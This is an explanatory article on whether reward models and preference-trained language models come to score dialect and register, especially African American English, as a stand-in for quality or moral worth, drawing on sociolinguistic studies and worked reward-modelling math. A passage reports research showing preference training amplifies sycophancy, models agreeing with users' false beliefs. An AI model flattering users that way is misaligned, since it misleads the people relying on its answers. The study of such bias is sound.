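# Register and dialect as proxies for moral quality in preference-trained language models

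## How people judge speakers by register and dialect

People judge a speaker's education, honesty and worth partly by grammar, accent and choice of words. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of human writing. Developers usually follow this with preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Because both the writing and the preferences come from people who judge speakers this way, researchers have begun to ask whether language models learn to do the same. If so, a model may score a way of talking when its developers want it to score how good an answer, an act or a person is.

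Work on this topic tends to conflate three claims: a model may rate a writer as less competent because of dialect, it may rate the writer as less moral because of dialect, or it may judge the same act differently when the act is described in another style. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since a person can seem both uneducated and honest. Research on human listeners has the same problem, which sociolinguists (linguists who study how language varies with social life) have been working on since about 1960.

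### Register, dialect and the standard variety

A register is a way of using language that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and sounds, shared by a regional or social group. Linguists often call a dialect a sociolect when class or ethnicity defines the group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) use that word for African American English (AAE), which mainly Black Americans speak. Other writers call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). The linguist Sharese King (2024) notes in *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety* that not all African Americans speak it and that some of its speakers are not Black.

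The standard variety is one dialect among others, the one that schools, courts and publishers favour. In the United States it is Standard American English (SAE). Mire and colleagues prefer the name White Mainstream English, because calling it "standard" presents white Americans' usage as neutral.

It is tempting to treat SAE as formal English and AAE as casual English. Each has both registers, though, as one message in four versions shows:

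| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | My brother is usually working in the evening, and he does not answer the telephone. | My brother's usually workin evenings and he doesn't pick up. |
| AAE | My brother be working in the evening, and he do not answer the telephone. | My brother be workin evenings and he don't pick up. |

The register changes across each row, as the speaker shortens words, drops the g of "working" and says "pick up" instead of "answer the telephone". Down each column, the grammar changes, with "be" replacing "is usually" and "he" taking "do" and "don't". The listener learns the same things about the brother from every version.

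Register and dialect vary together more than the table suggests. Many AAE speakers shift toward SAE on formal occasions (linguists call this codeswitching), so formal AAE is probably the rarest of the four combinations in writing. Some features also mark both casual register and AAE. Dropping the g is casual in almost any dialect, yet Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, include it among the eight AAE features they examined. Comparing a casual AAE tweet with a polished SAE paragraph therefore can't show whether register or dialect affected the reader's judgment. Researchers can separate the two effects with matched pairs of texts that have the same meaning and differ only in register or only in dialect.

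Register is also a matter of degree. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, distinguish three levels. Their informal example is full of slang, internet abbreviations and stretched spellings. The casual version reads "Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird." The formal one is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." The casual sentence is already grammatically correct, and the formal one adds hedging, nouns in place of verbs, and distance from the speaker. People easily confuse correctness with formality, and Yu and colleagues found this confusion in a widely used dataset of informal sentences that annotators had rewritten as formal ones. They had a language model check 1,000 of the rewrites against strict criteria, and 98 passed. The annotators had often removed only the slang and the mistakes.

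### Class, ethnicity and the letter r

The way people speak tracks their class closely enough for a single consonant to show it. The classic demonstration is Labov's (1972) *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*. New Yorkers at the time varied in whether they pronounced the r in words such as "car" and "fourth". In November 1962, Labov visited three Manhattan stores, the expensive Saks Fifth Avenue, the mid-priced Macy's and the cheap S. Klein. He asked 264 staff the way to a department that he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "Fourth floor", he said "Excuse me?", and they usually repeated the words more carefully. He then walked out of sight and wrote down which r's he had heard.

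At Saks, 62% of the staff pronounced some or all of their r's, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at Klein's. Staff at the three stores did broadly similar work, and Saks seems to have paid less than Macy's, so income does not explain the order. Labov drew on the idea that sales staff borrow prestige from their customers. The pattern also held within Saks, where 46% of staff on the crowded ground floor pronounced some or all of their r's, compared with 74% on the carpeted upper floors.

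Ethnicity explained only part of the difference between the stores. Black employees made up 3% of the people Labov spoke to at Saks, 14% at Macy's and 25% at Klein's, and 94% of those at Klein's used no r at all. Labov read this as part of the same stratification, because employers gave Black workers the less desirable jobs. When he excluded the men, the other occupations, the Black and Puerto Rican staff and everyone with a foreign accent, the stores still ranked in the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps.

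Labov listed the method's obvious weaknesses. He worked from memory, without a tape recorder, and he knew which result he was hoping for, so he may have heard doubtful r's in the way that fit his hypothesis. The finding is hard to dismiss because his later, tape-recorded survey of the Lower East Side reproduced it, including an odd pattern by age that he had not predicted. Guy recounts in *Saks vs. Macys* that other researchers went back to the stores in 1986 and 2009.

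Few people at Klein's pronounced the r, but they did so more often when they spoke carefully, rising from 5% to 13% in "fourth" and from 8% to 18% in "floor". At least some of the lowest-ranked speakers therefore shared the view that pronouncing it was better. That ranking had recently reversed, with no change in the consonant itself, only in who used it. Before the Second World War, New York's schools taught that the pronunciation without r was correct and that sounding it was provincial.

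### Nonstandard grammar has rules

Linguists hold that no dialect is better than another as a system, and that nonstandard grammar is as regular as standard grammar. King's teaching materials cover two features of African American English that illustrate this.

Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "He be working" means that he usually or often works. Standard American English has no verb form for this and needs an adverb. A listener who hears the sentence as an incorrect version of "he is working" misses the habitual meaning.

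The dropped copula is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "He working" for "He is working". (The copula is the verb "be" when it links a subject to what follows.) Speakers drop it according to grammatical rules, not out of carelessness. They can leave it out where SAE would allow a contraction, but they rarely drop "am", and they keep the verb at the end of a clause. SAE doesn't allow a contraction there either, which is why "he's here" is fine but "I know where he's" is not.

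King and the linguist John Rickford trace these rules in the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a leading prosecution witness in the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing the teenager Trayvon Martin. Jeantel dropped the copula in "where he at" and kept it at the end of "the area that his daddy house is", as the grammar predicts. Members of the public called her an idiot. One juror said that Jeantel had used phrases the juror had never heard, and answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether Jeantel was credible.

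That juror may have distrusted the dialect, or simply not followed it. Even professionals often misunderstand AAE. Taylor Jones and colleagues (2019) played recordings of AAE to 27 Philadelphia court reporters, all certified as at least 95% accurate. The reporters transcribed 59.5% of whole utterances correctly and paraphrased 33% correctly. Any study of how people judge AAE speakers therefore has to account for listeners who have misheard them.

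A federal court accepted the linguists' account in 1979. Eleven Black children in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sued their school board, and the judge heard expert witnesses, including Labov, on the structure and history of what the court called "black English". He found that a language barrier hindered the children in learning to read, and he attributed it to the teachers. He ordered the board to draw up a plan to help teachers recognise the children's home language and use that knowledge in teaching standard English.

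### Prestige, capital and indexicality

If dialects are equal as systems, people must rank their speakers on other grounds. Sociolinguists call the esteem that people openly grant to a form overt prestige, as New Yorkers did to the r pronounced at Saks. Covert prestige is the value that a nonstandard form has within a group, often without anyone admitting it. In Norwich, England, around 1970, Peter Trudgill asked people which pronunciations they used and compared their answers with his recordings. Many men claimed to use the local, nonstandard forms more than they did. Trudgill suggested that they associated those forms with working-class toughness and wanted that quality for themselves.

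The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known account of why overt prestige persists, in essays that appeared in English as *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991). He compared talk to goods on a market, where some ways of speaking are worth more than others. Linguistic capital is command of the most valued variety. Children of educated parents acquire it at home without effort. Schools then reward it as though it were talent, employers treat it as a qualification, and it leads to income and authority. Bourdieu considered it crucial that people who lack this capital accept how the market values speech. The staff at Klein's who pronounced an r when they spoke carefully would be an example. So would the lower middle class in Labov's later survey, who used more r in their most formal speech than the class above them, a pattern Labov attributed to linguistic insecurity.

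Covert prestige is hard to fit into Bourdieu's theory because it seems to create a second linguistic market, where different ways of speaking are valued. Bourdieu answered that such markets exist but stay local. A Norwich vowel that earns a speaker respect in the pub loses its value in front of a judge or a bank manager. That seems broadly right about institutions. But the theory is mainly about authority and education, so it explains why a standard accent sounds clever much better than it explains why one would sound honest.

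Linguists use the term indexicality for the process by which a linguistic form comes to suggest a kind of person. The term comes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who called a sign an index when it points to something that regularly occurs with it, as smoke points to fire. In rough outline, the process begins when one group uses a form more often than others do, and listeners notice and come to link the form to the group. They then associate the form with traits they already attribute to the group. Eventually the form suggests those traits directly, even when the speaker has no connection with the group and the listener is not thinking of it.

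A linguistic form can have several social meanings at once, and which one stands out depends on the setting and the listener. According to research summarised in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025), American listeners tend to think speakers sound more intelligent when they say "working" and more Southern when they say "workin". Unconventional spellings suggest youth, a relaxed manner, edginess or lower intelligence.

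Listeners can infer a speaker's attitudes from pronunciation. According to King and Rickford, a prosecutor in San Diego had a prospective Black juror removed during jury selection for stressing the first syllable of "police", a pronunciation common in AAE. The prosecutor called it evidence of an "unfriendly feeling" toward law enforcement.

### The matched-guise experiment

People do not reliably report their own prejudices, so researchers needed an indirect way to measure them. Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced one in 1960 in Montreal, where French and English speakers lived side by side on unequal terms. They recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in French and in English, then played the recordings to French-speaking and English-speaking students as though each came from a different person. The students rated each voice for traits such as intelligence, dependability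 and kindness, and Lambert's team compared the two ratings of each speaker. Because the speaker and the content were the same in both recordings, known as guises, any difference between the ratings had to come from the language and what listeners associated with it.

The English guises did better on most traits. French-speaking listeners also favoured them, which is what Bourdieu's theory would lead one to expect.

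Researchers have since used the matched-guise design to study dialects, accents and single sounds. Written versions don't need an actor. Nguyen and Rosseel gave readers pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "nvr" and "never", and asked how formal each tweet was and how careful and how old its writer seemed. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to test language models. Studies often report an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the ratings. If one guise averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the other averages 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. A d of about 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

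The method has limitations. A performer may exaggerate one of the guises. Listeners hear a stranger's voice and have little else to go on, which probably makes the voice matter more than it would between colleagues. Those who suspect the purpose of the study may also soften their ratings to be tactful.

Listeners usually rate speakers of the standard variety higher on status traits such as intelligence, education, ambition and confidence. They sometimes rate nonstandard speakers higher on solidarity traits such as friendliness and generosity, especially when they share the speaker's background, but many studies find no such compensation. Howard Giles found both patterns in Britain in the early 1970s. His listeners rated speakers of the prestige accent, Received Pronunciation, as more competent, and rated speakers from South Wales and Somerset higher on integrity and social attractiveness.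 Because integrity is a moral trait, Giles's result is enough to rule out a simple rule that nonstandard speech sounds immoral.

### Warmth, competence and where morality falls

The social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues argued in 2002 that people judge other groups on warmth, meaning whether the group has good intentions, and competence, meaning whether it can act on them. People see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. These two dimensions roughly match the ones used in matched-guise studies, where status ratings correspond to competence and solidarity ratings to warmth.

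Warmth includes both morality and sociability, but Colin Wayne Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto showed in 2007 that these are distinct. Honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness are moral traits, while friendliness, likeability and warmth are social ones. A con artist, for example, can be very sociable but immoral. A single rating of warmth doesn't separate the two, and a rating of how educated speakers sound doesn't measure morality, so a researcher who wants to know whether a dialect makes its speakers sound less moral has to ask specifically about honesty or trustworthiness.

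A British study led by Alice Paver, which Courthouse News reported, had 180 people listen to ten accents. Their ratings of how likely a speaker was to commit crimes depended more on the speaker's perceived social status than on how trustworthy, kind or honest the speaker seemed. Listeners appear to have inferred class from accent and criminality from class, relying little on any judgment of character. That inference might harm a defendant as much as an open belief that he was a liar, and a questionnaire about honesty would miss it.

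### Housing calls and an alibi

*Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes the best-known field experiment on American dialects. John Baugh, a Black linguist who grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, could speak AAE, Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican Americans) and SAE. He telephoned landlords who had advertised apartments in newspapers around San Francisco. He called each landlord three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. Every call opened with the same sentence about the advertised apartment, and each dialect had its own false name and return number. The researchers counted how often the landlords agreed to a viewing.

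| Area | White residents (%) | SAE (%) | AAE (%) | Chicano English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7 | 57.6 | 79.3 | 61.9 |
| Oakland | 32.5 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| Palo Alto | 84.9 | 63.1 | 48.3 | 31.9 |
| Woodside | 94.7 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

The call totals for the five areas add up to 989, which the percentages suggest is the number for each guise. The SAE guise did about equally well everywhere. The AAE guise had a rate of 79.3% in East Palo Alto but only 28.7% in Woodside, and did better than the SAE guise in the two areas with the largest Black populations. A general dislike of nonstandard grammar would not produce that pattern. Landlords seem to have inferred the caller's ethnicity from speech and treated the caller differently depending on the neighbourhood. Nobody mentioned race, so this is covert bias, meaning that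 the way a person talks or writes is enough to trigger it. Overt bias appears when someone names the group or the dialect.

Since Baugh played all three parts and knew the purpose, he might have exaggerated two of them. To check, the researchers mixed his recordings with those of 20 other speakers and asked 421 Stanford students to guess each speaker's ethnicity and sex. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The students classified even his least recognisable guise correctly slightly more than four times in five. This shows that the guises were recognisable, but exaggerated ones would have been too. In a further experiment, listeners could distinguish the dialects by the word "hello" alone.

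The study shows that landlords plainly treated callers unequally. It did not measure what the landlords thought of the callers, and it contains no ratings of honesty. A landlord who refused a viewing may have expected trouble with the rent or complaints from neighbours, or may simply have disliked Black people.

For *Dialect on Trial*, King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022) recorded a 32-year-old Black professor from California giving a mock alibi, a two-minute account of his weekend of the kind a suspect might give to the police. He recorded it once in AAE and once in SAE, with almost the same wording. In an excerpt that King reproduces, the SAE speaker woke up "around" nine and later "went" to the grocery store, while the AAE speaker woke up "'round" nine and "had went", which can be an ordinary past tense in AAE. The researchers randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to one version and told them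 nothing about the man.

Most listeners in both groups thought the speaker, a professor, was a Black man from a lower- or working-class background without a college degree, even when he spoke Standard American English (SAE). The African American English (AAE) version made listeners more likely to hear him as Black and less educated, and they thought it more likely that he was involved in a gang. Listeners judged his credibility, trustworthiness and class about the same in both versions.

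Hofmann and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the speaker seemed less trustworthy and more working-class in AAE, but King and colleagues list both among the ratings that did not differ. The lack of a difference is weak evidence, because a study with some 58 listeners per version has a good chance of detecting a medium effect but will often miss a small one. The gang rating is more surprising. It is a belief about conduct that would be damning in a courtroom, and it differed between the versions even though trustworthiness did not, much as the expectation of crime did among Paver's British listeners.

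In their second *Dialect on Trial* article, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) again played listeners a Black man's account of his weekend in one of the two dialects, but this time told half of each group that it was an alibi. Listeners who heard AAE rated his character worse and his criminal propensity higher. They also thought him lower in status and, as in the earlier experiment, less educated. The evidence of a penalty is weaker on character than on education, because the earlier experiment found no difference in trustworthiness, though its gang rating makes that result hard to call reassuring.

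### Preference training

Developers of language models collect large numbers of human judgments. In the usual procedure, as Mire and colleagues describe it, annotators see a prompt and two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any text a single score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the choices directly. The score is meant to measure something like helpfulness or safety, but a model can come to rely on a proxy, a feature it uses in place of the intended quality because the two occurred together in the training examples. Length is one known proxy, and dialect or register could be another. Annotators choose between whole answers, so their choices don't show how much the content or the wording influenced them.

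## How a reward model can come to score style as goodness

Style can get into a reward model's score in more than one way, and one of them needs no prejudice on anyone's part.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe, with choices that come from human annotators, from a language model prompted to judge, or from both. The formula assumes that every text has a score r, and that the chance of someone preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

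P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score means something only in comparison with another.

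Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small component that outputs one score for a whole text. They run it on pairs of answers in which annotators have marked a winner. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the winner leads by two points, and 2.13 if the winner trails by two. Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the total loss. Using any feature of the text that helps predict the choices reduces the loss, whether or not annotators chose because of that feature.

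### A proxy without prejudiced raters

Suppose that raters ignore style and choose only on a text's true quality, m. Let s be the text's formality, with both variables scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the correlation between m and s be 0.5, so that formal texts in this collection tend to be better, perhaps because people who write carefully also check their facts.

The reward model can't measure m exactly, because it can't run the code, look up the citation or find out whether the advice works. All it has is a noisy indication, x = m + e, where the error e also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to m and s. The best linear prediction of m has the form ax + bs, and its weights have to satisfy two equations:

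2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

(The 2 is the variance of x, the 0.5 on the left of each equation is the covariance of x and s, and the right-hand sides are the covariances of x and s with m.) The solution is a = 0.43 and b = 0.29. Formality gets a positive weight because it carries some information about quality that the noisy indication does not.

If this prediction is used as the reward, two texts that look equally good but differ by one unit of formality get scores 0.29 apart, which gives the more formal one a 57% chance of being preferred. The less formal text has to look two thirds of a unit better to get the same score.

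If the noise has variance v, the weight on formality is b = 0.5v / (0.75 + v). The weight is zero without noise, when the model can recognise quality perfectly, and rises to 0.13 when v is 0.25 and 0.40 when v is 3. The example suggests that style will count most where goodness is hardest to detect. This is a concern for scoring moral quality, since a text alone often gives little sign of whether its writer is honest.

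Economists call this kind of inference statistical discrimination when an employer makes it about a job applicant. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) showed mathematically that, for linear prediction with two groups, the best predictor uses group membership when it is available and gives it more weight as the noise grows. This holds even with unlimited data, unbiased targets and the same noise for everyone.

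Hiding the group from the predictor also causes errors. Without s, the best weight on x in the example is 0.5, and the model would predict only 0.25 for texts one unit more formal than average, although their true quality averages 0.5. With s, the predictions are right on average for formal and casual texts alike, but a formal and a casual text of the same true quality get different scores. Statistics can't determine which error is worse, because that depends on what we consider fair.

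This is a simplified linear picture of a learned reward. A real reward model is a neural network that has to find its own features, and it fits choices instead of quality itself, which would shrink the gap slightly. Still, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a similar problem in real reward models. The researchers used a public dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preference labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest, so raters' tastes could not affect the labels. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data.

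| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test (%) | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

An ordinary test, on data like the training data, would have missed most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is a realistic case. Both qualities did count towards the reward here, so the experiment shows models confusing two relevant qualities, not rewarding an irrelevant one.

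Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give tone as an example of the same difficulty. Questions about work mostly get formal answers, so the data contain few informal answers from which a model could learn how good those can be. In principle, the solution is data that include every combination of such features. Such data would be hard to collect for dialect, because formal AAE is probably rare in writing.

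### When raters prefer the style

Raters may also like formality for its own sake. If they choose responses by m + cs, where m is quality, s is formality and c is the weight they give formality, the fitted score will include cs even if the model detects quality perfectly.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove a preference they share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that when raters work under stress, collecting more labels averages out their independent errors but not a bias in one direction. The paper presents a hypothesis without data on raters, but the statistical point holds for any shared bias, including a shared opinion of how educated people write.

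*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a lean becomes a gap in reward. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but its argument applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as formality. For each pair of one formal and one casual answer, the share of raters who prefer the formal one can be converted into log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, formal answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds over all pairs is positive. Formal answers can therefore win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. For example, if they win 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten and lose 99% to 1% in the tenth, the average is negative.

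The average is positive if raters like formality, but also if the formal answers were better, and preference labels alone can't separate these explanations. One group of raters might judge only true quality, while another judges by the noisy indication x, with a weight of 0.43, and adds 0.29 for each unit of formality. Given what the model can detect, the two groups make nearly the same choices, so the model ends up with nearly the same scores. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not reveal which group had produced them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

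Separating the routes requires outside evidence, such as an independent check of quality or a test in which raters compare texts that differ only in style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran such a style test. They added length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers, then compared the choices of people and reward models on the same pairs. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

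Jargon, a mark of technical register, is the most relevant of the five. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators slightly preferred answers with jargon, choosing them 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Yet the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the altered jargon pairs, and people liked jargon less in isolation than the training labels would suggest. This looks more like a proxy than a faithful copy of human taste. But the people in the test hadn't labelled the training data, so a difference in taste between the two groups may explain part of the mismatch.

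A reward model's preference for a style may come from pretraining as well as from the labels. Reward models start out as language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that they keep some of those models' leanings even when developers train them on identical preference data.

### How training enlarges a small gap

Developers then tune a language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, the version before tuning. In the ideal case, as Shapira and colleagues and Christian and colleagues both write it, the result is

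tuned probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β (beta) sets how strongly the reward affects training, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels, and tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(β × reward gap). A reward gap of 0.5 with a β of 4 multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4.

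The table shows how this affects a model that has two equally good answers to a prompt, one formal and one casual, when the formal answer's reward is 0.5 higher.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Formal share, from 50% (%) | Formal share, from 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62 | 15 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 88 | 45 |
| 10 | 148 | 99 | 94 |

A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the formal answer 62% of the time. If the model wrote formally half the time before tuning, then with β at 1 the tuned model writes formally 62% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β at 4, it writes formally 88% of the time. At that same β, the gap of 0.29 from the worked example, which no rater intended, produces a 76 to 24 split.

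Some papers instead define β as the strength of the penalty and divide the reward by it. Lamparth and colleagues do this, and in one experiment they used a value of 0.02, which corresponds to 50 in the notation here. Reward models differ in scale and real training stops short of the ideal solution, so 50 can't simply be put into the formula, but it does suggest that 4 is not an extreme choice.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the best known of these methods, expresses the reward as a scaled logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after tuning to its probability before, plus a constant for the prompt. The same preference labels then push the model in the same direction.

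Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In roughly 30 to 40% of cases, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

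The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The average reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak, because under strong optimisation a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. The change also depends on how varied the base model's answers are. A chatbot that almost never answers in AAE can lose very little of it, however large the reward gap. Register has more room to change because chatbots write both formally and casually.

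### Four things a model might do

A lower reward for casual or AAE text might reflect prejudice against the people who write that way, but four different behaviours are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

| Behaviour | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model scores a text lower | Scores for two versions of the same answer that differ only in style |
| The model rates the writer lower | Separate ratings of the writer's competence and honesty for each version |
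| The model judges the described act more harshly | Verdicts on the same act, told in each style |
| The model serves the user worse | Answers to the same request in each style, graded by people who don't know which style the user wrote in |

A lower score from the reward model mainly affects how the tuned model writes. A developer could reasonably want formal answers to legal questions without the model attributing any traits to people who write casually.

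In a confession, the writer is also the person who did the act, so a harsher verdict on the casual version may come from a lower rating of the writer rather than of the act. Having a bystander report the same facts in both versions avoids this by separating the writer from the person who did the act.

When the question is how well a model serves its users, the relevant style is in the prompt rather than the answer. If a reward model gave every answer to an AAE request five points less than the same answer to an SAE request, the tuned model would be exactly the same as it would be without the penalty, because the five points cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula and Z absorbs them in the formula for tuning. An audit that averaged scores by dialect would still appear to show serious bias. The harm arises if the dialect of the request changes which answer scores best, for instance if a simplified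 or condescending answer scores best only when the user writes in AAE.

The four behaviours may well occur together, but finding one doesn't show that another is present. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) caution in *RATE* that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a model tuned using that reward model.

### Matched pairs and imperfect rewrites

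All of these tests rely on matched pairs. The average difference in score over many pairs estimates the average treatment effect of the style.

Making the pairs is difficult because researchers often have a language model rewrite each text, and the rewrite tends to change more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues showed this with a feature that ought to be irrelevant, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then told a language model to change only the opening. One garbled review had a reward of −7.6. The new version no longer began with a vowel, but the language model had also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Someone who took this pair at face value would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points.

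The remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typing errors, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect on the reward, because the typing errors are gone from both.

The correction also matters for real reward models, where it made the apparent effect of length much smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be largely an artefact of careless measurement, but that seems too strong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that this affected the scores from all five reward models they tested. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them.

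Rewriting twice assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. Both assumptions are doubtful for dialect. A language model that turns AAE into SAE will probably also correct spelling and smooth the phrasing, while one that turns SAE into AAE may produce a caricature. A misspelling might also lower the reward more in an AAE text than in an SAE one, in which case the effects don't simply add.

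Rewriting can also lose meaning. Changing "He be working" to "He is working" removes the habitual sense, and a second rewrite cannot recover it from the new sentence. It is also unclear which changes should count as unwanted. The spelling "workin" is an error in a study of grammar but part of the style in a study of casual register.

Small rule-based edits are cleaner. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of answers and changed nothing else. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy in picking it out fell by an average of 22.6%. A researcher could also edit a single dialect feature by rule, as long as the rule follows the dialect's grammar. A program that deleted every "is" would produce "I know where he", which is ungrammatical in every dialect. Writers fluent in both varieties can produce whole texts that are natural in each, but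 they work slowly and may exaggerate one variety, as Baugh may have on the telephone.

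## What web text and pretraining contribute

Most of a reward model's training happens during pretraining, before it receives any preference labels. The underlying language model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly from the web. Developers choose which text to include, and their choices affect how much African American English (AAE) the model learns from and what kind.

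### How developers choose the text

Most web text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps that turned it into FineWeb, a widely used dataset. FineWeb's makers blocked adult sites, kept pages that a language detector scored at 0.65 or more for English, dropped repetitive or badly formed pages, and removed near-duplicates. About 15 trillion tokens remained. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which a model processes text.)

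Many developers also apply a quality filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Developers pick a small reference set that they consider good, such as Wikipedia or published books. They turn each document into a list of numbers that summarises its wording, and train a classifier to distinguish reference documents from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developers keep the top-scoring fraction. An ideal classifier would give each document the score

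score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

where the two terms are the document's probability among reference texts and among web pages. A document that is equally probable in both gets 0.5. One that is nine times as probable in the reference set gets 0.9, and one that is nine times as probable on the open web gets 0.1. Nobody has to dislike a style for it to score badly. It is enough that people who write encyclopedias and books seldom use it.

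Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether this score measures quality. They reasoned that if it did, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict even low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself, because clean examples are easier to learn from. This held for mixtures of clean and dirty documents that they built themselves, but not for the subsets chosen by quality filters. They concluded that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

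Developers still have a good reason to filter, since models trained on the selected text usually do better on standard tests, though many of those tests resemble school exams. *Gaperon* (2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, leans towards subjects that help on such tests. In *SmolLM2* (2025), FineWeb-Edu produced better scores on exam-style questions, while a dataset with more conversational text produced better scores on two tests of everyday reasoning. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), small models each trained on a single web register differed substantially in their test scores. Choosing a filter is therefore partly a choice of register, and the tests that developers care about influence which register they choose.

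FineWeb-Edu used a newer method, with a language model's ratings in place of a reference set. Llama 3 70B Instruct rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on 450,000 of these ratings was used to keep pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a newer model, shows that developers still use the dataset. Llama 3 70B Instruct had itself gone through preference training, so any preference it had for formal prose could pass into the pretraining text of later models, a possibility that would be worth testing.

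### Whose writing a quality filter keeps

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3 in 2020. Its reference set was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit the question because they are all the same kind of publication, and the researchers could look up census data for each school's location.

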